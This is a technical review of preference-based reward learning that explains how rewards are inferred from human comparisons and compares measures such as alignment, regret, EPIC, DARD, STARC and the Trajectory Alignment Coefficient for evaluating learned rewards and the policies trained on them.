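# Comparing preference-based reward learning methods by objective performance and user experience

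## How preference-based reward learning works and what a comparison compares

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot or another artificial agent what a person wants by asking that person to compare behaviours. For example, the person might watch two motions of a robot arm and pick the better one. A program uses a series of these answers to estimate a reward function, which assigns each behaviour a number that is higher the more the person wants that behaviour. The agent then acts to get as much reward as it can. The idea grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal.

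Engineers normally write reward functions by hand, and it is easy to get them wrong. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded once its camera detects no more dirt, and that may therefore just cover the dirt up. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but steering a robot arm with many joints is hard, and people do not always want a machine to act as they would. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) cites research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Picking the better of two motions takes less skill than writing a reward function or demonstrating the task, but each answer carries very little information, so much of the research aims to learn more from fewer answers.

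Many methods now learn rewards from preferences. A claim that one outperforms another can mean different things, depending on which part of the method changed and what the researchers measured.

### The loop

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, taught a simulated robot arm to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. Their procedure has the same steps as most others:

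1. The program shows the person two or more behaviours. Each one is a trajectory, meaning a record of what the agent did over a stretch of time, or a segment, a short piece of a trajectory. One such question is a query.
2. The person answers, usually by picking the better behaviour.
3. The program adjusts its estimate of the reward function to fit the answers so far.
4. The program picks the next query, either at random or by computing which question would teach it the most (active query selection), and goes back to step 1.
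5. The agent turns the estimate into behaviour. It can search for a motion that scores highly, or it can train a policy, the rule by which it picks its actions.

The order of the steps varies. Merker and colleagues gave their participants ten queries per task, then scored the final estimate. The generic algorithm in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) includes step 5 in the loop. The agent trains for a while on the current estimate and adds its new attempts to a store, which supplies the next queries. The store initially contains random behaviour, so a person who teaches such an agent from scratch spends the early queries choosing between two bad attempts.

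Some methods do not learn a reward function. Wirth and colleagues explain that a program can instead fit the policy directly to the person's answers, or fit a model that predicts which of two behaviours the person would prefer.

### From an answer to an estimate

Many robotics methods describe a trajectory by a handful of features, which are measured quantities that might matter to the person. For the coffee arm these include the distance to the laptop, the height above the table, the distance to the person and how upright the cup stays. The reward is a weighted sum of them:

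$$R(\xi) = w_1\,\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\,\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_k\,\phi_k(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, the $\phi$'s are its features and the $w$'s are weights for how much the person cares about each feature. Learning the reward then means finding the weights.

The program also needs an assumption about how a person with given weights would answer. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

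$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The number $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. When it is zero, the person is equally likely to pick either behaviour, and as it grows, the person picks the one with the higher reward more reliably.

Suppose the true weights are (0.7, 0.3), trajectory A has features (1, 0) and trajectory B has features (0, 1). Then A has a reward of 0.7 and B has a reward of 0.3, a gap of 0.4. The person picks A with probability 0.60 at rationality 1, which is hardly better than chance, and with probability 0.88 at rationality 5.

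The formula depends only on the gap between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward would not change any answer. Increasing the weights has the same effect as increasing rationality, so weights five times as large at rationality 1 would again give 0.88. The two therefore cannot be estimated separately from answers alone, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating rationality requires a calibration task whose reward is already known. Most programs assume a value for rationality and fix the scale of the weights.

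A person's mistakes can help a program learn how much better one option is than another. If someone picks A over B six times in ten, the program can roughly estimate the gap, provided it makes the right assumption about how rational the person's choices are. When the person always picks A, the program learns only that A is better, not by how much.

The program can now use the formula to infer the reward function from the person's answers. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) does this with Bayes' rule, treating every answer as evidence. The prior probability of each candidate reward function is multiplied by the probability that a person with that reward would have given this answer, and the results are rescaled so they sum to one. For example, suppose three candidate pairs of weights are equally likely at the start and the person picks A.

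| Candidate weights | Before the answer | After it, rationality 1 | After it, rationality 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

How much a click changes the belief depends on how reliable the program assumes the person is. If the program assumes a rationality of 5 and the person again picks A, the top candidate's probability rises to 0.75. If the assumed rationality is too high, the belief therefore becomes too certain too fast, and one mistaken choice can take several queries to correct.

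If the person never errs, one comparison cuts the space of possible linear rewards in half. Jeon and colleagues show this with a robot that must cross a room with a rug in it. The person prefers the path around the rug, which rules out every reward function that favours walking on the rug. A comparison gives information only about features on which its options differ, so this one gives none about how much the person values reaching the goal, since both paths reach it.

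For rankings of three or more behaviours, the Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best behaviour from the full set, then the best from what remains, and so on. If the example also includes a trajectory C with features (0.5, 0.5), then at rationality 5 the person puts A first with probability 0.67 and then prefers C to B with probability 0.73. The full ranking A, C, B therefore has probability 0.49, compared with one in six under random ordering.

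These models are convenient but should not be taken as descriptions of how people choose. For instance, they assume that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. If a near-copy of A is added to the original pair, the predicted chance of picking B at rationality 5 falls from 0.12 to 0.06, even though the person has gained no real alternative. Kaufmann and colleagues review replacements, including a model that accounts for similar options and one in which people judge a segment by how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. Bradley-Terry is still the default, so competing methods often share its errors, and comparing the methods will not reveal those shared errors.

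### Bayesian estimates and neural reward models

Two broad families of methods use this approach. The Bayesian family is common in robotics. It keeps a distribution over a few weights, as in the table above but with a large set of sampled candidates instead of three. The spread of the samples shows how uncertain the weights still are, which makes expected information gain a natural way to choose queries. Merker and colleagues built a bank of 50,000 trajectories for each of their simulated scenes and drew their simulated users' queries from it. They scored the result using the trajectories that ranked highest under the learned weights, without training a policy.

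Such methods can work with about ten answers, but they rely on strong assumptions that somebody has supplied the right features and that the reward is simple. Bıyık writes that Bayesian learning becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows, so in practice the rewards are mostly linear. In a study from the same thesis, a robot played a form of mini-golf with eight targets, and each user assigned the targets scores. Under a linear reward, the best shot always lies near a corner of the region the robot can reach, so the reward cannot represent a user's preference for a target in the middle. Bıyık replaced the linear reward with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that assumes little more than that similar trajectories earn similar rewards. After 15 queries, the Gaussian process predicted users' choices significantly better than the linear reward did. *Simultaneous Forward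 and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulation, where the linear model stopped improving before its error in predicting preferences fell to 10%, while a Gaussian process kept improving.

Neural methods replace the hand-picked features with a neural network that takes the agent's observations and actions and outputs a reward for each moment. The reward of a segment is the sum of these rewards. Paul Christiano and colleagues made this design prominent in 2017. *PB²* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which draws pairs of segments from the agent's own experience, has a person choose the better one in each pair, adjusts the network so that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the choices, and trains the policy on the network's output with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward therefore changes while the policy is learning from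 it.

A network of this kind can represent far more complex rewards than four weights can, but it usually needs more answers. The datasets that Kaufmann and colleagues survey range from tens of labels to millions. The network also gives a single best guess with no measure of uncertainty, which leaves active query selection little information for choosing the next question. Researchers address this by training several networks and looking at where they disagree, or by approximating the uncertainty around one trained network, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does. Because networks can estimate uncertainty in these ways, the families are less distinct than they seem.

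### What changes when the method changes

A "method" in this field combines at least five parts, and any of them may be responsible when a new method does better in a comparison. The person's answer may be a choice between two options, a ranking, a position on a slider or a richer form of feedback. Queries may be chosen randomly or actively. The reward model may be linear, a Gaussian process or a neural network. The agent may plan, choose from a bank of trajectories or train a policy, which can be done in many ways. The fifth part is the interface, which includes everything the person sees, reads and clicks on.

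A new method often changes several components at once. *SENIOR* (2025), for example, combines a new way of selecting queries with a new way of making the agent explore. If the combination gets a better final score, researchers can't tell how much each part contributed unless they also test the parts separately.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), annotators name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and compare two trajectories on each. This changes both the form of the answer and the reward model, which has to score a trajectory separately for every criterion. On real robots, the method beat the next best one by 38 percentage points on average. The simulated tests are more informative because the researchers varied parts of the method. On a task of rearranging objects, the full method succeeded in 84% of runs. When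 they kept the learned reward model but averaged its scores over the criteria and trained the policy by a different technique, success fell to 18%. When they kept their policy training but used a single overall preference, success was 79% with the same number of comparisons.

On that task, the freeform answers added five points, which is within the statistical noise, and the way of using the reward accounted for most of the remaining gain. The headline figure doesn't separate these effects, so a reader who saw only that figure would attribute the whole gain to the questions. The freeform answers helped much more on a second simulated task, which required a combination of speed and placement that was absent from the training data. Throughput there was 1.19, compared with 0.73.

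Adding a single sentence to the screen can change several parts of a method. In one condition, Merker and colleagues told people which feature the robot was unsure about and asked them to focus on it. This changes the interface, but their program also treats each answer as evidence about that feature alone and chooses queries accordingly, so the response model and query selection change too.

### Four outcomes

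Researchers judge preference-based reward learning methods in four ways. Reward accuracy is how closely the learned reward function matches the true one. Behaviour is how well the agent performs when it acts on what it has learned. Training effort is how many answers the person gives, how long they spend teaching and waiting, and how much physical or mental work they do. User experience is how people judge the teaching process and its result.

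These measures don't always rise and fall together. Learned weights of (0.9, 0.1) are some way off the true (0.7, 0.3), but they still rank A above B, so the agent behaves perfectly if those are the only options. Conversely, a network may predict nearly all of a person's choices but overrate some rare kind of behaviour, and training a policy on the network's output will then favour that behaviour. Accuracy and effort can also diverge, because the most informative query may be hard for the person to answer or take so long to compute that they have to wait.

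People's experience of a method depends on what they can see of it. Merker and colleagues tested two improvements separately with twelve participants: an on-screen explanation and a better starting belief about the weights. Both made the learned reward more accurate. The explanation also lowered the workload that participants reported, while the better starting belief left it unchanged. This is unsurprising, since participants could not see the starting belief, which works inside the program. On average, they ranked the version with the better starting belief and no explanation last of the four versions, but with so few people the differences in ranking could easily be chance.

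People's preferences can also differ from the true reward used to measure performance. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) had five volunteers compare segments of simulated behaviour and showed them each segment's true reward to help them decide unclear cases. For some pairs, most volunteers still chose the segment with the lower reward. The paper's explanation is that high-reward behaviour can look clumsy or indirect to someone watching it. A method that learned these preferences accurately would earn a lower true reward but might well please its users more.

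## Measuring the accuracy of a learned reward

In simulation, researchers can choose a reward function, called the ground-truth reward, and write a program, called a simulated user, that answers queries according to it. They can then compare the learned reward with the ground-truth reward. A real person's reward function is hidden, so researchers can usually only test how well the learned reward predicts that person's further answers.

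Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed the measures that robotics researchers use. Some compare the learned weights with the true weights, and others compare the reward that the resulting behaviour earns. Fewer measures test predictions, and only these work without a ground truth.

### Comparing weights

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights $\hat w$ and the true weights $w^*$:

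$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\hat w \cdot w^*}{\|\hat w\|\,\|w^*\|}$$

Alignment is 1 when the learned and true weights point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they are opposite. Learned weights of (0.9, 0.1) have an alignment of 0.96 with true weights of (0.7, 0.3). Multiplying the learned weights by five doesn't change the alignment, which is useful because a person's choices can't reveal the scale of the weights.

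Some researchers instead use the mean squared weight error, which is the average of the squared differences between the learned and true weights. In the same example, it is 0.04. It does change when the weights are multiplied by five, so it makes sense only if both sets of weights have the same scale.

Bayesian methods keep many candidate weights, and researchers average over them in different ways. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) averages the weights first and then computes the alignment of the average. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) computes the alignment of each candidate and then averages the results. Suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and half the candidates are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1). The first calculation gives a perfect 1, although no candidate is right, and the second gives 0.71. Alignment figures from two papers are therefore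 comparable only if both papers average in the same way.

### Comparing the reward earned

Let $\xi^*$ be the best available trajectory under the true reward $R^*$, and let $\hat\xi$ be the one that the robot picks using the learned reward. The returned reward is simply $R^*(\hat\xi)$, the true reward of the robot's choice. Two other measures compare it with the best possible result:

$$\text{relative reward} = \frac{R^*(\hat\xi)}{R^*(\xi^*)} \qquad\qquad \text{regret} = R^*(\xi^*) - R^*(\hat\xi)$$

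A perfect choice has a relative reward of 1 and a regret of 0. Some papers also report relative regret, which is 1 minus the relative reward. Researchers invert the ratio if all rewards are negative, and must rescale the rewards first if they can have either sign. Regret works with rewards of either sign, but doubling the true reward doubles the regret, so regrets from different tasks are hard to compare.

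For a Bayesian method, researchers can average regret over the candidates. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) does this in a study with 101 participants and also reports alignment. Reporting both is sensible because alignment describes the reward function itself, wherever the robot uses it, while regret describes one choice in one situation, such as carrying dishes through a particular kitchen. The robot may do worse in another kitchen.

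### Predicting a person's answers

Researchers can also set aside some of a person's answers, learn the reward from the rest and see how well it predicts the ones they held back. Prediction accuracy is the share of held-out answers for which the option with the higher learned reward is the one the person picked. Log-likelihood also takes account of how confident the predictions were:

$$\text{log-likelihood} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{learned reward})$$

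It is 0 for a program that was certain and right every time, and falls below 0 as the predictions get worse.

Accuracy and log-likelihood can disagree sharply. If a person chooses A over B only 60% of the time, as in the earlier example with rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 and a rationality of 1, even the true reward predicts only 60% of the answers, with an average log-likelihood of about -0.67. A learned reward that gives A a 99% chance is just as accurate, but its average log-likelihood is about -1.85, far worse than the -0.69 of a coin flip. Accuracy means little unless we know roughly how consistent the person is, and it doesn't reveal overconfidence.

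The measured accuracy also depends on the held-out queries. *Event2Reward* (2026) tested a network that compares successful robot attempts with failed ones. Its accuracy was 99.3% when the successful attempt was option B but 92.6% when it was option A, so a test with only one order would have missed part of the error. On one task, the network's accuracy was 70%, but there were only ten test pairs and the uncertainty interval ran from 20% to 100%.

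A reward that predicts preferences better does not always train a better policy. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found marked differences in log-likelihood between methods, but the policies trained on their rewards performed about equally well across 12 tasks. For language models, how well accuracy predicts performance depends on how the reward is used. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicted how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers. When researchers trained a language model on the reward, performance also depended on whether the two models came from the same lineage. This is probably because picking a finished answer is close to what the accuracy test measures, whereas training produces new answers that the test may not cover.

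Studies with real people can sometimes create a ground truth by telling participants what to prefer. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), for example, the instructions said that a robot could cross grass but might use more energy there. The researchers could then compare the learned rewards with a known one. A low score in such a study may mean that the method learned badly or that participants followed their own preferences instead.

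### When the same alignment gives different behaviour

Wilde and Alonso-Mora use a simulated robot to show how the measures conflict. The robot drives at constant speed along Dubins paths, which consist of arcs and straight lines, and can vary how tightly it turns. The reward has two features, the path's length and its squared jerk. Squared jerk captures abrupt changes in acceleration and represents discomfort or risk. Both features are costs, so all the rewards are negative.

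The true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and two estimates are off by the same amount in opposite directions. The second scene differs from the first only in where the goal is.

| Weights | Alignment | Reward, scene 1 | Regret, scene 1 | Reward, scene 2 | Regret, scene 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), true | 1 | -5.84 | 0 | -3.39 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | -5.92 | 0.08 | -3.56 | 0.17 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | -6.36 | 0.52 | -3.39 | 0 |

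The two estimates have the same alignment and the same squared weight error, 0.01. Their regret differs, but which one has the lower regret depends on the scene. The estimate (0.4, 0.6) is clearly better in the first scene, while (0.6, 0.4) leads to the best possible path in the second. (The paper prints a relative reward of 0.1 for that path, evidently a misprint for 1.) Averaged over both scenes, (0.4, 0.6) has the lower regret, but adding a third scene could reverse that.

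An error in the learned weights may leave the robot's path unchanged or make it much worse. The planner, the program that turns weights into a path, does not respond smoothly to them. Many different weights can lead to the same path around an obstacle, but once the weight on path length is high enough, the robot suddenly switches to the other side.

### How bad it can get, and how bad it usually is

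Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove two worst-case theorems. First, if the alignment is less than perfect, there is no limit on the regret, however close the alignment is to 1. Second, the relative reward can be high in a training scene and still be arbitrarily close to 0 in a test scene.

A small example shows why the first theorem holds. Suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), the estimate is (0.6, 0.4), and the robot can either stay put, with features (0, 0), or make a move with features (100, -125). The estimate gives the move a reward of 10, so the robot makes it. The move's true reward is -12.5, so the regret is 12.5. Making both of the move's features ten times as large raises the regret to 125 but leaves the alignment at 0.98.

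This requires features that can grow without limit. Real features usually have a limited range, which limits the regret a small error in the weights can cause. The theorems prove that bad cases exist but don't establish how common they are, and the paper doesn't identify which features make them likely.

Its experiments give some idea of typical cases, covering a car on Dubins paths (three features), a driving simulator (four features) and a robot arm that serves drinks (eight features). For each task, the researchers drew 100 random sets of weights and treated every set as a possible estimate of every other. They repeated this with 40 random draws and calculated how strongly the measures correlated for each simulated user and scene.

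| Task | Alignment and relative reward, mean correlation | Relative reward in training and test scenes, mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Driving | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Serving drinks | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Higher alignment tends to come with better behaviour, but the link is weak and varies a lot. For individual users and scenes on the driving task, the correlation between alignment and relative reward ranged from -0.39 to 0.96. In some scenes, almost any reasonable estimate was good enough. In others, an alignment of about 0.95 corresponded to a relative reward below 0.25 on a scale normalised for each scene. Good results in training carried over much better for the drinks robot than for the other two, so one test scene may be enough for some tasks but misleading for others.

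These correlations come from random weights rather than learned ones. A good method produces estimates that are mostly close to the truth, and the correlation among those could be higher or lower. The results are still a good reason to report regret over several test scenes, one of the remedies the paper suggests.

### Different numbers, same preferences

Alignment also requires the learned and true rewards to use the same features. A neural network's internal weights don't correspond to anything in the true reward, so researchers have to compare the two functions' outputs. Subtracting one output from the other doesn't work well, because reward functions with very different outputs can represent the same preferences.

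Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not which behaviour is best. Conversely, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out in *STARC* (2023) that a reward function with tiny values and its negative are numerically almost identical but rank all behaviour in opposite orders.

Potential shaping is another harmless change. It gives every state $s$ of the environment a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for moving to states with a higher potential:

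$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. For example, an agent might get an extra point for each step towards a goal and lose a point for each step back. Without discounting, walking back and forth earns nothing extra, and every route from the same start to the same goal earns the same total of extra points. The shaped reward therefore leads to the same best behaviour as the original, although it may look completely different.

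### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores both kinds of change. They call it Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, and it works as follows:

1. Researchers choose a set of transitions on which to compare the two reward functions. A transition is a single step from one state to the next.
2. They remove any shaping from both functions. For each transition they subtract the average reward for leaving the first state, add the discounted average reward for leaving the second, and subtract a constant.
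3. They calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of adjusted rewards and convert it into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

The adjustment in step 2 is:

$$\text{adjusted reward} = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,m(s') - \gamma\,\bar m$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for leaving state $s$ when the action and the next state are drawn at random, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over randomly drawn states. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving $s$ by some amount, it lowers $m(s)$ by the same amount, so subtracting $m(s)$ cancels the change. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

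Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, even if the environment later behaves differently. This matters because a reward can be wrong in ways that don't show at first. If a person prefers A to B to C and the robot learns A, C, B, it behaves perfectly until A is out of reach, and then goes to C. The guarantee is loose, though. The regret can be at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R\|}{1-\gamma} \times \text{EPIC distance}$$

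where $\|R\|$ is the typical size of the true reward and $K$ is larger when the chosen transitions poorly cover what the agent actually does. The same assumptions already limit regret to $2K\|R\|/(1-\gamma)$ for any two rewards, so the theorem adds information only when the distance is below 0.125.

In the paper's maze experiment, a reward learned from simulated preferences had a distance of 0.07 from the true reward, and an agent trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and agents trained on them did badly.

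The researchers also built a reward to expose a weakness in EPIC. It matched the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it offered a larger reward than the goal. An agent trained on this reward failed, but the reward's EPIC distance was only 0.02 on transitions from an agent moving at random, because that agent rarely reached the spot. The distance rose to 0.40 on transitions from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, so the choice of transitions can determine whether EPIC detects a serious error.

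### Impossible transitions and DARD

To calculate its averages, EPIC pairs each state with randomly chosen next states, whether or not the agent could reach them in one step. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that this includes steps such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Such steps never appear in the training data, so a learned reward's output for them is close to arbitrary.

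The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) is calculated in nearly the same way as EPIC, but it uses a model of how the environment changes to draw next states that the agent could plausibly reach. Its developers tested it on a reward that was equivalent to the true one for possible transitions and random noise for impossible ones. Agents trained on this reward did well. With transitions from random behaviour in a simulated arm task, its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and 0.53 under EPIC.

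The same task included two learned rewards. Agents trained on the first earned 82.3, about as much as with the true reward, while agents trained on the second, which was learned from preferences, earned 32.8. The EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for the second reward (0.165) than for the first (0.182), which is the wrong order. DARD distances ranked them correctly, at 0.050 for the first and 0.064 for the second. That gap is small given how differently the agents performed, so DARD distances are better for ranking rewards than for judging how much worse one is.

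DARD makes sense only if the environment will work the same way after training. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly on tasks where neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, as when a robot moves in tiny steps and its reward is its distance from the goal. The differences between rewards are then so small that noise in the learned reward can exceed them.

### What STARC proves

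Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison, or STARC. These also treat two rewards as equal if they differ only in how they spread the reward over an action's possible outcomes, as long as the average for the action is the same. One version replaces the reward for each transition with

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\right]$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward that some fixed policy, such as acting at random, would collect from state $s$, $S'$ is the next state that the environment produces, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible next states. Researchers then rescale the adjusted rewards to a standard size and measure the distance between them.

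A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower limits on worst-case regret, up to constants, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. The STARC paper measures this regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible policies, and proves that EPIC gives no such guarantee. When that gap is small, a loss that is small relative to the size of the reward can be nearly everything the agent could have gained.

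In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance, a moderate improvement. In larger environments, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates can be very inaccurate. In a simulated arm task, the estimated distance was 0.90 for a reward equivalent to the true one, which should have had a distance of 0, and 1.71 for the opposite reward. The estimates still ranked the test rewards in a sensible order.

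Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when researchers have sampled only a small share of the transitions, and that computing STARC's value function $V$ can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, the step these distances were meant to avoid. All of these distances also need a ground-truth reward for comparison, so they are mainly useful in benchmarks and simulation.

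### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a measure that needs only a person's ranking of some behaviours. Despite its name, their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient has nothing to do with the angle between weights. It uses Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for comparing rankings:

$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

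$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person. The result ranges from -1 to 1.

The paper's example is a self-driving car whose reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and -50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% chance of crashing is worth 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. They agree with the reward on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 - 1)/6, or 0.67.

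When there are no ties, the coefficient is twice the prediction accuracy minus 1. It therefore shares accuracy's main weakness, since a mistake about a near-tie counts as much as a mistake about a crash. Potential shaping can change the coefficient only if the behaviours in a pair start from different distributions of states. This matters for methods that compare short segments from different moments of a task.

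The number of comparisons needed is unclear. Muslimani and colleagues found that, in a small grid world, results from 12 ranked trajectories (66 pairs) correlated highly with results from 1,200 trajectories. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested whether the coefficient could predict which trained racing agents an AI judge would prefer, and found that it did clearly better than chance only after about 100 preferences.

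Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, later tested whether the coefficient helps people who write rewards by hand. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander to match an expert's preferences. Everyone could see the total reward their weights gave each example landing, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The group with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload.

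The difference in landings was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The study is also about hand-tuned rewards, so it suggests that the coefficient is useful feedback for a designer but doesn't test whether it correctly ranks methods that learn rewards from preferences. The paper also uses the coefficient as a training objective for learned rewards. A method trained this way has an advantage if researchers score it with the coefficient, so a fair comparison would need another measure too.

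### Which measure answers which question

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders several of these measures from weak to strong. The weakest require only that the learned reward lead to the best action, and the strongest require it to match the true reward everywhere. A weak measure is enough for a robot that will keep doing one task in one place. If the reward will be used in new situations, researchers need to know how it ranks behaviours that the robot doesn't currently choose. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient partly for this reason, and partly because training policies for its long tasks would take a lot of computation.

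The choice of measure can also affect what a method learns. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) introduces a method that selects queries to improve whichever measure researchers specify. A method may therefore do well on a measure because it was designed to improve that measure.

| Question | Suitable measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Did the method learn how much each feature matters? | Alignment | True weights for the same features |
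| How much is lost by acting on the learned reward? | Regret or relative reward, over several test scenes | The true reward and a way to find the best behaviour |
| Does the reward predict a real person's choices? | Held-out accuracy and log-likelihood | Further answers from that person |
| Does it rank behaviours as a person does? | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | The person's ranking of varied behaviours |
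| Is a neural reward close to the true one, even if the environment may change? | EPIC | The true reward and broad coverage of transitions |
| Is it close in an environment that will stay the same? | DARD or STARC | The true reward, plus a model of the environment for DARD or value estimates for STARC |

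## Measuring the behaviour that a learned reward produces

In many studies, researchers score the agent's behaviour instead of the learned reward itself. They train a policy on the learned reward, then use the ground-truth reward to measure its return, the total reward it collects in one run of the task. For a task with a clear goal, such as opening a drawer, they may report the success rate instead. When there is no ground truth, people can watch the behaviour and rate it.

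Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used a typical procedure. Every 10,000 training steps, they froze the policy, ran it ten times without exploration, and averaged the true return or the success rate. A simulated user answered the queries.

### Is the reward or the training at fault?

A policy may score badly because the learned reward favours the wrong behaviour, or because the training algorithm failed to find the behaviour that a good reward favours. Wen, Lou and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) that the policy's score alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes. The two problems can also make each other worse. If the queries show the agent's own attempts, poor exploration gives people little worth comparing, so the reward improves slowly, which slows the agent's learning.

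A common check is to train another policy on the true reward with the same algorithm. If that policy also fails, the learned reward is not the only problem. The second policy also gives a natural scale for the results:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{J(\text{learned}) - J(\text{start})}{J(\text{true}) - J(\text{start})}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average true return, and the formula compares the policy trained on the learned reward, the policy trained on the true reward, and the policy before training. If their returns are 500, 900 and 100 respectively, the normalised return is 0.5, so training on the learned reward produced half the improvement that training on the true reward did. Wen and colleagues use this formula for language models, while many robotics papers divide the first policy's return by the second's. The measure is imperfect because a learned reward can rank behaviours correctly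 and still be harder to train on than the true one, for example if its value changes abruptly from moment to moment.

SDP, a method proposed by Muslimani and Taylor, shows how hard it can be to attribute an improvement to the learned reward. It collects 50,000 steps of random behaviour, labels them all with the lowest possible reward, and trains the reward network on these labels before making any queries. It also puts the random behaviour into the agent's memory and trains the agent for a while, so that the first queries show new behaviour. The first step changes the reward, and the second changes both the agent and the queries. In a test with numerical ratings as feedback, either step alone gave worse results than both together.

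### Rewards that cannot train a new agent

Researchers usually score the policy that trained alongside the learned reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the finished reward could train a new agent. They froze the reward, trained a randomly initialised agent on it, and scored both this agent and the original one by the true reward.

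Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is its speed minus a penalty for effort. A simulated user compared 2,000 pairs of short segments. The researchers kept the number of comparisons the same but varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of questions, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each, giving 50 new agents per setting.

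More practice improved the original agents but made the new agents worse. Anyone who scored only the original agents would therefore have recommended the setting whose rewards were least reusable.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the cause is the mix of segments the simulated user compared. With 8 million steps, the original agent soon ran well, so most of the segments showed good running. The reward network was therefore trained on few examples of the stages between falling over and running, which a new agent has to get through. With 1 million steps, the segments covered bad, middling and good behaviour more evenly. This explanation fits the data, but they didn't test it, for example by adding poor segments to the 8-million-step dataset.

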